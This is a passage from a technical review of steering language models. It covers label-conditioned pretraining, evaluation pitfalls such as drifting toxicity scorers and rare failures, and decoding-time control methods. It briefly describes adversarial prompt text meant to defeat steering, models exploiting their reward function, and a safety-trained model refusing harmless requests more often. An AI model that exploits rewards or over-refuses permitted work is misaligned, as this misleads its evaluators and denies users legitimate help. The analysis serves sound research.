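This experiment changes both the timing and the quantity of labels, since the models that had labels early also saw more labelled text. Korbak and colleagues link the improvement to the quantity of feedback. A run with labels on only the first half of the data would have helped to separate the two effects. Adding new tokens also disrupted the fine-tuned models, whose alignment and capability dropped for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, a third of the shorter run.

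Other features of the comparison favour fine-tuning. Even the shorter run used 10% of the training budget for feedback, while the instruction-tuning projects that the paper cites used 1.6% or less. The team also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because the results weren't competitive. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining a small model on plenty of labelled text works better than fine-tuning it on less, but it doesn't show that the advantage comes from introducing the labels early.

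#### The cost in capability

Conditional training did little harm to performance on general text. The models predicted the last word of a passage slightly better than standard models did. Of the alternatives to standard training, conditional training also came closest to standard performance after fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks. The models' samples were somewhat less varied but did not collapse into repetition.

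In programming, all the feedback-trained models fell further behind the standard one on HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work. Filtering closed the gap when the model had 100 attempts per problem, but conditional training did not. The label in this task reflected how tidily the code was formatted, so a model could follow it and still write programs that failed.

### Labels that name the source

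A developer doesn't have to score documents if the corpus comes with useful labels. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each web document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. Their method, MeCo, resembles CTRL, with two changes. The loss excludes the label, so the model learns to use domain names but not to predict them. The last 10% of training uses no labels, because a model trained only with labels works badly without them. On one set of hard science questions, such a model scored 28.8% without a label, compared with 42.7% for a standard model.

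Gao and colleagues mainly wanted faster training. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens. A standard model averaged 55.7% after 160 billion tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. They also found gains at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model only once, but argue that repeat runs would vary little.

The domain names also gave some control. On a test of everyday knowledge, without worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% with no label, 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan and 60.9% with that of a trivia website. Inventing a suitable address for each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com, also raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, but barely changed a standard model's score. With Wikipedia's address in front, toxic output was several times less likely than in ordinary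 generation. The model wrote these samples without a prompt, so no other text in the context could weaken the label's effect.

MeCo shows that a model can still respond to its labels after a final training stage without them. But that stage removes part of the reason for labelling early, because it trains the model on unlabelled text of every kind, so the model again imitates the corpus by default. Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, left the label off only 1% of sentences, which slightly improved capability and made a negligible difference to alignment. Users of their model have to supply the good token every time, while MeCo users can omit the labels if they accept losing the protection the labels provide.

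An ablation found that the speed-up came mainly from grouping documents by source. Domain names turned into meaningless codes could do that as well as readable ones. But steering with an invented address depends on the words in it, because the model has never seen that address before.

### Tags for harmful passages

In 2025, Maini and colleagues trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a corpus they had scored for safety from 0 to 5. They tagged only the unsafe passages, inserting a harmfulness tag at random positions so that the tags made up about 5% of the length. The model learns to predict the tag where the text is turning harmful.

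At generation time, SafeLM leaves the tag out of the prompt. A search procedure compares several continuations and prefers those after which the model assigns the tag a low probability. Korbak and colleagues sample text given the label, from $p(y \mid \text{good})$, whereas SafeLM estimates the probability of the label given the text so far. Bayes' rule relates the two probabilities. SafeLM's model thus serves as its own classifier for unfinished text, but generation requires a search.

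Besides adding the tags, Maini and colleagues filtered the corpus, rewrote harmful pages with explanatory context, and added educational texts about ethics and dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. Together, these changes cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4%, so the drop can't be attributed to the tags alone. The changes left standard benchmark scores intact but made the model refuse harmless requests somewhat more often.

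More relevantly, they report that a model which learns such a tag only during fine-tuning loses the association after further fine-tuning on harmless data. If this holds for larger models, labels learned in pretraining would last longer, even where labels learned in fine-tuning control the output just as well at first.

### Mancelle

Good and bad tokens, domain names and harmfulness tags each commit the developer to one way of dividing the corpus. *Steerable by Design* presents Mancelle-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters and 844 labels that describe what a text is about and how it is written. Users can combine these labels.

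#### Where the labels come from

The labels derive from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a small number of active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person could name. The team prepared the corpus as follows:

1. They cut documents into segments of 128 tokens and ran each segment on its own through Gemma 3 4B, a Google model. An existing autoencoder then indicated which of its 65,536 features were active.
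2. They kept 16,261 features that were neither too rare nor too common and that GPT-5.6 Luna judged consistent. When they checked 150 features by hand, they agreed with that judgement about 80% of the time.
3. They merged features with similar descriptions and selected the groups that best covered the corpus. This left 844 units, made from 7,208 features.
4. For each segment, they drew up to 48 active units as positive labels and up to 48 inactive ones as negative labels, usually far fewer of each.

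#### A channel that the text can't write to

In most labelled models, the label is part of the same token stream as the text. *Steerable by Design* explains the weakness of this approach using the example of a corpus drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without labels has to infer the source from the text so far, and its next-word prediction is an average over the two sources, weighted by the estimated probability of each.

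Suppose that a slang word has a probability of 1% in Wikipedia-style text and 20% in Reddit-style text. If the model assigns a 90% probability to the source being Wikipedia and 10% to it being Reddit, the word's probability is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$. If a few chatty sentences in the context lower the probability of Wikipedia to 50%, the word's probability rises to 10.5%. Whoever writes the context therefore controls the model's estimate of the source, unless the model receives the source as an input and doesn't need to estimate it.

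Mancelle puts the labels in a separate encoder. The decoder, which writes the text, reads the encoder's output at every layer, but no information flows back to the encoder. Text in the prompt can therefore contradict a label but can't change it.

When the user sets no labels, the model predicts each segment's labels from the preceding text. The team acknowledges that an adversary might exploit this. At full steering strength, the user's labels replace the predicted ones entirely.

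#### Splicing

A separate channel is no use if the model neglects it. The previous section described how a prompt that predicts the label leaves the model little reason to read it. For a continuation $Y$, context $C$ and labels $F$, the most that a model can gain from the labels is

$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F),$$

the uncertainty about the continuation that the labels remove and the context does not. The Mancelle team raised this amount by cutting documents at 15% of segment boundaries and shuffling the pieces that followed. An article about bread might then turn into one about tax law, and only the labels would announce the change. At these joins, the negative labels name features that the original continuation had and the new one lacks.

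In a comparison of 400-million-parameter models, splicing increased the effect of full-strength steering by 12.2% without changing fluency. But it seemed to weaken steering in ordinary models, which have no labels to explain the sudden changes of subject.

#### Steering strength and fluency

After pretraining, the team fine-tuned Mancelle-3B on conversations that included about 361,000 replies written around an unrelated theme. They then asked the model to answer ordinary questions while bringing in one of 100 concepts. A language-model judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency.

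The most informative comparison models are versions of Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023. Two were fine-tuned on the same themed replies, but with the theme given in the prompt, either as an instruction or as a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels. Their results show how much fine-tuning can achieve without labelled pretraining.

| Model | How it receives the concept | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
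|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Labels computed from example texts | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B | Labels predicted from a one-sentence description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Mancelle-3B | Labels whose descriptions best match the concept | 1.10 | 1.74 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Instruction, no training on themed replies | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Instruction, trained on themed replies | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
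| Pythia-2.8B | SteerLM-style list, trained on themed replies | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Instruction | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |

Fine-tuning alone, with an instruction in the prompt, gives the strongest steering in the table. *Steerable by Design* points out that this baseline benefits from instructions that had the same form in training and in the test. The SteerLM-style model has no such obvious advantage, but it steered about equally well and wrote more fluently. It chose its attributes by matching descriptions, as in Mancelle's third row. On clean prompts, then, the experiment gives no evidence that labels need to be introduced during pretraining.

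Mancelle's control is also hard to set to a moderate level. Its concept score rose only from 0.27 without steering to 0.37 at half strength, then jumped to 1.00 at five sixths of full strength and 1.31 at full strength. Steered answers can be odd. When the model was steered towards loans and mortgages and asked why Kobe beef is expensive, it compared the beef to a blue-chip stock with favourable credit risk. Describing a concept to avoid steered the model towards it. Reversing the labels for the concept itself worked much better.

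Human ratings support the judge's concept scores more than its fluency scores. People's ratings matched the judge's 60% of the time for concepts and 42% of the time for fluency. Two people gave the same rating 54% of the time for concepts and 59% of the time for fluency.

#### Robustness

Mancelle has a clearer advantage when the prompt contains adversarial text designed to remove the requested concept. Across four kinds of test, Mancelle-3B kept 81% to 98% of its concept score, while the instruction-trained Pythia kept 33% to 85% and the SteerLM-style Pythia kept 36% to 82%. The instruction-trained model started with such a high score that it still finished ahead of Mancelle in one test, but behind in the other three.

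This protection covers only text input. An adversary with access to the model's internal activity can weaken Mancelle's steering about as much as other models' steering. Labels in a separate channel are therefore most useful to a company that runs the model itself and lets users supply only the prompt.

Mancelle and Pythia also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so the 3B results can't isolate the effect of the labels.

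#### The controlled comparison

For a fairer test, the team trained Mancelle-400M and two ordinary models on the same documents. One ordinary model had 399 million parameters, close to Mancelle-400M's 412 million. The other had the same decoder as Mancelle-400M but no encoder, and 286 million parameters. Mancelle-400M reached a concept score of 1.51 with a fluency of 0.85. The 399-million-parameter model, fine-tuned separately for each concept, reached at most 0.93 while staying fluent.

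After the adversarial tests, Mancelle-400M still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the 399-million-parameter model scored at most 0.83. Most of this gap existed before the tests, and the ordinary models kept about the same share of their starting scores. The controlled study therefore supports the claim of stronger steering but not, by itself, the claim of greater robustness.

It also lacks the baselines that did best at 3B, which were models trained to follow a concept in the prompt. The ordinary models did train on the themed replies, but their input didn't indicate the theme, so those replies were close to noise for them.

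The same study reveals a substantial cost in capability, which the paper's discussion of limitations passes over:

| Model | Average of six benchmarks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 | General knowledge (MMLU) | Working programs (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-400M | 0.154 | 20.8% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary, 399M | 0.221 | 30.0% | 10.4% |
| Ordinary, 286M | 0.213 | 29.0% | 11.0% |

At 3B, Mancelle trails the fine-tuned Pythia by a smaller margin, 0.317 to 0.338. The team attributes this gap to nearly ten passes over the same data. Repetition can't explain the 400M gap, because the ordinary models made a similar number of passes over the same documents. A smaller decoder can't explain it either, because the 286M model has an identical one. Splicing also made little difference to benchmark scores. One possible cause is that the model trained with labels taken from the real next segment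 but has to predict them itself when answering questions.

All of this comes from one preprint about small models. Nobody has yet shown whether the robustness persists, or the capability gap closes, in models as large as those in general use.

### The price of choosing early

Developers have to choose pretraining labels before they know everything they will want to control. *Steerable by Design* calls this a major issue with the approach, because a developer who picks a few signals and later needs another has to restart the whole training pipeline. For example, a model with good and bad tokens for toxicity can't use them to avoid giving medical advice. By contrast, a developer using Quark can change the reward function, rescore the pool and fine-tune again.

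Mancelle's 844 units reduce the problem. The team trained a small add-on that translates a sentence into a combination of existing labels, so a new concept doesn't require retraining the model. But the units can express only distinctions that Gemma's features captured and the team kept. They also describe text without rating its quality, so a developer who cares about factual accuracy may find no combination of topics and styles that corresponds to it.

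The compute needed for labelling varies widely. MeCo uses domain names, which take no compute to produce. Korbak and colleagues expect a reward model to need little compute compared with pretraining, because it can be much smaller than the model being trained. They also cite Google's PaLM 2, which got good results for toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its data. Mancelle's labels require running a 4-billion-parameter model over the entire corpus. This took 5–10% of the compute budget because the team reused a small corpus many times. For a corpus large enough to use only once, they estimate that labelling would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

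The two approaches could work together, though none of these four studies combined them. A model that learned to follow labels during pretraining might need less training in a Quark-style loop, and the loop could supply high-scoring text that the corpus lacks.

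## Measuring whether the control works

A low average toxicity under the top label doesn't prove that the label works. The model may have become less toxic under every label, the scorer may have changed since someone measured the baseline, or the average may hide rare but severe failures. A developer can check for these problems in four steps:

1. Generate text under every label from the same prompts. This catches labels that the model ignores.
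2. Score the text with a judge that played no part in training. This catches text that earns a high reward without being good.
3. Score every system in a comparison with the same version of the judge. This catches apparent progress that comes from the scorer.
4. Report how often failures occur over many attempts, as well as the average score. This catches rare failures.

### Requesting every label

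During Quark's training, toxicity fell under the worst label as well as the best. Comparing the initial model with the trained model under the best label therefore mixes the effect of the label with a shift in the whole model. To isolate the label's effect, a developer has to compare labels on the same trained model, with the same prompts and sampling settings. A run without a label is also useful, because some users will forget to set one.

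Luo and colleagues tested their model this way on MATH500 after the offline stage of its training. They put one of four comments before each problem, and did the same with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that had not been trained on feedback labels.

| Comment in the input | Accuracy, feedback-trained | Accuracy, chat model | Average length, feedback-trained | Answers with code, feedback-trained |
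|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully positive | 68.5% | 76.2% | 605 | 22.7% |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 77.5% | 722 | 46.3% |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 76.6% | 659 | 74.3% |
| Fully negative | 17.1% | 77.4% | 1,442 | 55.6% |

The feedback-trained model clearly responds to the comments. But the base model solved 63.8% of the problems without any comment, and only 4.7 points of the 51.4-point range lie above that score, so the model mostly learned to do worse on request. A developer who had tested only the fully positive comment would have seen a small improvement and couldn't have told whether it came from the comment or from the extra training.

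The chat model's scores differ by 1.3 points, or six to seven problems out of 500, which could be due to chance. The model may still be able to vary its answers. Luo and colleagues told it to expect a certain critique, which is an odd way to ask for a bad answer, and a direct instruction might have worked. They also report only one comment of each type, so the table can't show how much the exact wording matters.

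The test should also record changes that nobody requested. The second comment was that the answer was correct but verbose, and the answers did get 19% longer, but accuracy fell by 7.4 points and the share containing code doubled. Chang and colleagues measure such side effects in their rewriting tests separately from miscalibration, how far a model overshoots or undershoots in the requested direction. Miscalibration improved within model families, but side effects stayed severe in every model they tested.

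Average scores can make a label look more useful than it is. A simple supplement is the probability that a random output under the better label outscores a random output under the worse one:

$$A = P(r_{\text{better}} > r_{\text{worse}}).$$

Leaving ties aside, an $A$ of 0.5 means no control and 1 means complete control. If the scores under both labels follow normal distributions whose averages differ by half a standard deviation, $A$ is 0.64. With thousands of outputs per label, that difference would easily pass a significance test, but a user who compared one output from each label would find them in the wrong order 36% of the time. The result also depends on the prompts, which should include some that conflict with the label, as in the tests described earlier.

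### Using a judge from outside the training loop

The summarisation experiment in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* shows how far the training reward can differ from an outside judge's assessment. The ALT team trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, using Quark's new tokens as labels in one version and phrases such as "Excellent" in the other. The reward came from a model trained on human preferences between summaries. The team compared both versions with a published PPO model, using GPT-4 to judge summaries of 1,000 posts.

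| Summaries by | Reward-model score | GPT-4 win rate against PPO | Average length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (reference summaries) | 2.89 | not tested | 32.6 | 11.84 |
| Model before this training | 2.89 | not tested | 31.3 | 1.96 |
| PPO | 3.38 | – | 67.5 | 2.29 |
| Quark | 3.52 | 36% | 49.4 | 1.82 |
| ALT | 3.58 | 50% | 46.1 | 2.20 |

Quark scored higher than PPO on the reward model but won only 36% of the comparisons against it, with a margin of error of about 3 points. On 100 news articles, Quark won 40%, with a margin of about 10 points. ALT had the highest reward but only tied with PPO in the comparisons.

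Length is one possible cause. GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, and PPO's summaries were over a third longer than Quark's. However, ALT's summaries were even shorter than Quark's and still won half of their comparisons, so length could explain Quark's whole deficit only if ALT's summaries were otherwise much better than PPO's. If each extra token multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, and this alone explains Quark's 36% win rate, then ALT would beat PPO about 66% of the time at equal length. The published figures can't rule this out. A developer with the individual judgements could settle this by comparing only pairs of similar length.

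A published example suggests another cause. In the post, a woman who is afraid to tell her parents about her boyfriend asks for advice. Quark's summary is mostly sentences copied from the post. It ends with "I really need that right now" but omits the request for advice, so the reader can't tell what she needs. Copying would also fit Quark's low perplexity, since sentences already in the input are easy to predict. But one example can't show how often Quark copies, and ALT's summary of the same post also copies a long phrase.

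GPT-4 can't replace human readers, but at least it did not supply the reward here. In the ALT dialogue experiment, by contrast, GPT-3.5 both labelled the training samples and judged the results, so the 49% increase in harmless and very helpful responses could partly reflect GPT-3.5's quirks.

Testing with a different classifier does not guarantee an independent result. Detoxify, a widely used open toxicity classifier, was trained on data from three competitions that Jigsaw ran, so it shares Perspective's definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers have used Perspective to filter training text, to supply training labels and then to grade the resulting models. A model that reproduces Perspective's mistakes then scores well, because the test contains the same mistakes. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with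 public weights reported alongside them. They also want researchers who use a language model as a toxicity judge to publish its settings and system prompt.

It helps to apply the outside judge after every round rather than only at the end. If the training reward keeps rising while the outside score levels off or falls, further rounds are probably teaching the model to exploit the reward function.

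### Keeping the scorer fixed

Lu and colleagues reported an average maximum toxicity of 0.196 for Quark in 2022. By 2023 the figure had fallen to 0.148, only because Perspective had changed. A new method that matched Quark exactly would have appeared to cut toxicity by a quarter if its 2023 score had been compared with the 2022 figure.

The ALT paper avoids this error when it compares ALT with Quark, but makes it when it claims a 62% reduction in toxicity relative to PPO. That figure compares ALT's 0.082, scored in 2023, with PPO's 0.218, scored in 2022. If PPO's score had fallen in the same proportion as Quark's, it would have been about 0.165 in 2023, and the reduction would be 50%, which is still large but nearly a fifth smaller than claimed.

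Even this correction is rough, because updates to the scorer affect systems differently and no single conversion factor can translate old scores into new ones. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published outputs of six detoxification systems in 2023, most kept their relative positions. But UDDIA, a 2022 method, looked worse relative to the others than it had originally, and a model trained further on non-toxic web text looked better.

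They found the same problem in HELM, a benchmark that had scored 37 models as it added them over about six months. When they rescored the stored outputs in April 2023, the share of text rated toxic changed for 13 of the models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, even though its outputs were the same.

Many of the changes were corrections. The phrase "Are you developing an IoT product" had a toxicity score of 0.78 in the original data and 0.02 in February 2023. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, went from 0.87 to 0.01. The newer scorer was presumably better, but comparing its scores with older ones was still a mistake.

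Rescoring only the continuations is not enough either, because the old scores also determine which prompts count as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found that models looked less toxic when only the continuations were rescored than when the prompts were rescored too. They recommend publishing all generated text with its scores and the date of scoring, and treating results from earlier papers as not safely comparable if the outputs were not released. For a benchmark that keeps adding models, they suggest rescoring a control set of texts each time. If those scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore the outputs of every earlier model.

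Perspective is still active as of October 2026, but such rescoring will no longer be possible once it closes at the end of December. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas after February, and it will not help users migrate. A full comparison on the standard test involves 250,000 continuations per system, so anyone without an existing quota can no longer run one.

Switching to another hosted service can recreate the problem. OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always points to the latest version, so the model behind it can change between two experiments. A classifier with downloadable weights keeps giving the same score, provided the developer records which version produced each result. It will gradually become outdated as slurs and coded language change, but the developer can then rescore all the systems with a newer version.

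### Averages and rare failures

A model can improve on average and still fail more often. Suppose model A always writes text with a toxicity score of 0.05. Model B scores 0.04 in 99% of cases and 0.95 in the other 1%. B has the lower average, 0.049, but over 25 attempts at a prompt, the chance of at least one severely toxic text is

$$1 - 0.99^{25} = 22\%.$$

The average maximum toxicity separates the two clearly, at 0.05 for A and 0.24 for B.

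The number of attempts matters as much as the failure rate:

| Failure rate per output | 5 outputs | 25 outputs | 100 outputs | 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Worst-case figures are comparable only if both tests use the same number of outputs per prompt. HELM uses five continuations per prompt and Quark uses 25, so their maximum toxicity scores can't be compared.

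The table assumes that every output has the same risk of failure. If the 1% average instead comes from a tenth of the prompts, each with a 10% failure rate, then only 9.3% of all prompts produce at least one failure in 25 attempts, but the chance is 93% for people who write the risky prompts. A developer should therefore also report results for separate groups of prompts, including the group with the worst results.

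Quark's toxicity probability of 3.5% means that about 350 of the 10,000 test prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. At least about 350 of the 250,000 continuations, or 0.14%, were therefore toxic. The share could be as high as 3.5% if all 25 continuations of each of those prompts were toxic. Even at the lowest rate, a million continuations of similar prompts would include about 1,400 toxic ones. Lu and colleagues present Quark as a tool for encouraging certain behaviour and say that it does not guarantee safety.

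A small test can also show no failures when the true failure rate is substantial. If a developer draws 25 outputs and all are fine, the true rate could still be as high as 11%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent outputs with no failures.

### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

All these counts depend on the classifier's idea of a failure. Hartmann and colleagues collected evidence of several systematic errors in Perspective:

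- **Identity terms and dialect.** In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective also flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often.
- **Missing context.** The classifier sees a text without its speaker, target or conversation. It can mistake replies that oppose hate speech for hate speech, and it often misses hatred that readers recognise only from background knowledge.
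- **Language.** It rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.
- **Length.** It scores only the first 501 characters. This hardly affects 20-token continuations, but an insult at the end of a long reply would go unnoticed.

A score of 0.5, the usual cut-off, does not mean that half of readers would find a text toxic. Jigsaw scaled the score on a collection in which half of the texts were toxic, unlike almost any real source. Researchers have also used other cut-offs, such as 0.7, often without reporting them. Results at several cut-offs would show whether a ranking depends on this choice.

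Training can carry these errors into the model's behaviour. If the classifier gives harmless sentences about gay people bad scores, they get worse labels, and the model learns to avoid the subject when given the top label. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models inherit the scorer's biases. To detect this avoidance, a developer can count how often the initial and trained models mention particular groups when continuing the same prompts. To check whether the classifier is the cause, the developer can score pairs of sentences that differ only in the identity term.

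A model can also get a low toxicity score by being evasive. One of the ALT paper's sample prompts begins a sentence about President Obama's support for hate crimes legislation. ALT completed it with the claim that he thinks it important "to recognize the nuances and complexities of each situation". This isn't toxic, but it has almost no content, which a toxicity score doesn't measure.

### What perplexity misses

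Good writing is not always predictable, so low perplexity is an imperfect sign of quality, though researchers often use it as one. In the summarisation experiment, the human-written summaries had a perplexity of 11.84, while every model's was below 2.3, so ranking by lowest perplexity would put the human summaries last. In the ALT team's dialogue data, the responses that human annotators had preferred had a perplexity of about 190.

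Part of this gap arises because the summarisation test used the model from before reward training as the scorer, and that model gives low perplexity to its own most likely summaries. Lu and colleagues likewise describe perplexity under GPT-2 XL as a proxy for how far the trained model has moved from the original. A small change suggests that the model has stayed close to the original and a large rise suggests that it has drifted too far, but a fall is not evidence of better prose. Quark had the lowest perplexity of all the summarisers but lost most of its comparisons with PPO.

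Another version of perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, and it can be just as misleading about the model's own writing. In Lu and colleagues' experiment on repetition, GPT-2 with standard training on Wikipedia text had a perplexity of 24.2. Training with Quark and an added loss term against repetition raised it to 28.0. Yet human raters gave the Quark model's output 3.92 for fluency and the standard model's only 1.89, because the standard model repeated itself constantly when it always chose the most likely token.

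*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), an evaluation suite for methods that steer language models, measures language quality more directly by having a language-model judge score fluency. It also tests knowledge, maths, language understanding and instruction following. It reports each result at several steering strengths, both as an absolute score and as a change from the unsteered model on the same prompts. A developer could report the same results for every reward label, which would show whether the top label lowers toxicity but also leads to fewer correct answers. The developer would also need to check the fluency judge against human ratings.

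## Comparison with control at decoding time

Quark and similar methods train control into the model's weights, so generating text afterwards takes about as much compute as before. Decoding-time control leaves the weights unchanged but requires extra computation for every output. Most decoding-time methods have to evaluate a text before it is finished, and they differ mainly in how they do that.

### The shared target

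Suppose a developer wants high rewards but also wants to stay close to the initial model $p$. If each unit of KL divergence costs as much as $\beta$ units of reward, the best distribution for a prompt $x$ is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A lower $\beta$ means stronger control. With $\beta = 0.5$, a text that scores one point more than another becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to it. PPO with a KL penalty moves the weights towards this distribution. Most decoding-time methods try to sample from it, or from something close to it, without changing the weights. Quark's top label gives a cruder version, in which every text in the top quantile gains the same factor and every other text drops out.

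A language model writes one token at a time, so it needs the target's probability for each possible next token $v$:

$$p^*(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\;\, \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta) \mid x, y_{<t}, v\big].$$

The initial model supplies the first factor. The second factor is an average over every way that model might finish the text after $v$. With ten plausible choices for each of ten remaining tokens, there are ten billion endings, too many to average over directly.

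A partial text should be scored by how it is likely to end. A classifier trained on whole reviews has little basis for scoring a fragment such as "The service was not", which may continue with "good" or "bad".

### Steering each token

Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM, 2019) changes the model's hidden states, the vectors the network computes before making a prediction. It applies a classifier to these vectors and uses the classifier's gradient to push them towards the wanted class. When Liu and colleagues ran PPLM with ten gradient steps, a 20-token continuation took 25.4 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds for plain GPT-2 Large.

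GeDi reweights the next-token probabilities and leaves the hidden states unchanged. It uses a second, smaller language model that can write in either of two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic. GeDi applies Bayes' rule to this model's predictions to compute, for every possible next token at once, the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class. It then multiplies the main model's probability for each token by this class probability raised to a power, for which Liu and colleagues used the recommended value of 30. At that power, a token that lowers the class probability from 0.50 to 0.45 keeps only 4% of its relative weight, which may be one reason GeDi's text had a perplexity of 60.

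DExperts, Liu and colleagues' own method, uses two extra models. They fine-tuned an expert $p^+$ on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert $p^-$ on toxic ones, and combined both with the main model:

$$\tilde p(v) \;\propto\; p(v) \left( \frac{p^+(v)}{p^-(v)} \right)^{\alpha}.$$

If the expert gives a word a probability of 1% and the anti-expert gives it 4%, then with $\alpha = 2$ the word keeps a sixteenth of its relative weight. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's is the factor by which the new word changes the odds that the text so far comes from the non-toxic collection. DExperts samples only from words in the main model's nucleus, so the extra models can't bring in words to which the main model gives very low probability.

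The extra models need little data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning, DExperts reduced toxicity roughly as much as GeDi did. The extra models can also steer a model whose weights are private. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 Ada returned only the 100 most likely next tokens, and reweighting those cut the toxicity probability from 51.5% to 11.1%.

A weakness of decoding-time control is that the extra models learn the subject of their training text as well as its tone. Liu and colleagues trained their sentiment experts on film reviews. The positive expert alone turned 43.8% of negative prompts positive, compared with 36.4% for the full method, but it tended to steer texts towards films and had a perplexity of 64.

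*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LM-Steer, which changes the last step of the network instead. A language model scores each word by comparing a vector for the context with an output embedding $e_v$ for the word. LM-Steer replaces $e_v$ with $e_v + \epsilon W e_v$. The matrix $W$ is learned once and is only 0.2% of the size of GPT-2 Large. The user sets the strength with $\epsilon$, and a negative value steers in the opposite direction. Since the change applies to the output embeddings of an otherwise frozen model, LM-Steer lies between training and decoding-time control.

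### Predicting how an unfinished text will score

Several methods train a prefix scorer, a model that estimates the final reward from the text so far. FUDGE (2021) trains a classifier on partial texts to predict whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. Controlled Decoding (2024) has the initial model finish many partial texts, scores the results, and trains the prefix scorer to predict the average reward.

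In *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), Deng and Raffel fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on graded texts to predict the final score after every token. At each decoding step, the small model scores the main model's $k$ most likely next tokens and adjusts their probabilities. It processes text only from left to right, so it can reuse its computations for the earlier text and process just the new token for each candidate.

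Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, argue that predicting the average reward is a mistake. In their example, one opening is equally likely to lead to an ending with a reward of 6 or −6, and another always leads to an ending with a reward of 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding ranks the second opening higher and misses the best text. They conclude that an opening should get the score of its best possible ending, however unlikely the initial model is to write that ending.

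The shared target gives a different answer. It ranks openings by

$$V = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\big],$$

which approaches the best ending for small $\beta$ and the average for large $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the risky opening is worth 5.3 and the safe one 4, so the target agrees with Rashid and colleagues. With $\beta = 10$, the risky opening is worth only 1.7. The order changes at a $\beta$ of about 3. Under strong control, later steps will steer away from the bad ending, so it hardly counts against the opening. Under weak control, the model may well write it. The average is therefore a reasonable score for gentle steering and a poor one for strong steering.

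Rashid and colleagues also wanted to reduce the computation needed for guidance. Their reward model, FaRMA, scores every token in the vocabulary in one call, whereas many earlier methods call the reward model separately for each candidate token. Training alternates between raising the score of the better of two finished texts relative to the other and moving the score of each partial text towards the highest score among its one-token extensions.

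The test used Llama 3.2 1B to summarise 100 Reddit posts, with a separate reward model as the judge. ARGS, one of the baselines, scores unfinished text with a reward model meant for finished text. CARDS samples text one segment at a time and resamples a segment if its reward is too low. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse outputs, without a separate reward model.

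| Method | Average reward | Total generation time |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.98 | 2 minutes |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 minutes |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 minutes |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 minutes |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 minutes |
| PPO (trained) | 2.05 | 2 minutes |
| DPO (trained) | 2.08 | 2 minutes |

The standard errors are between 0.14 and 0.19, so FaRMA, PPO and DPO are indistinguishable here. ARGS called its reward model 597 times per summary of about 60 tokens, while FaRMA's slightly shorter summaries took 53 calls. On a dialogue task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, PPO and CARDS both scored 1.92 and FaRMA scored 1.80, a difference that is again within the margin of error. A FaRMA reward model half the size of the language model cut the time further but scored only 1.41.

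FaRMA's replies were also more varied. Rashid and colleagues sampled ten replies to each dialogue prompt and measured how much they overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.24 for FaRMA, 0.29 without control, 0.42 for PPO and 0.86 for CARDS.

### Best-of-n sampling

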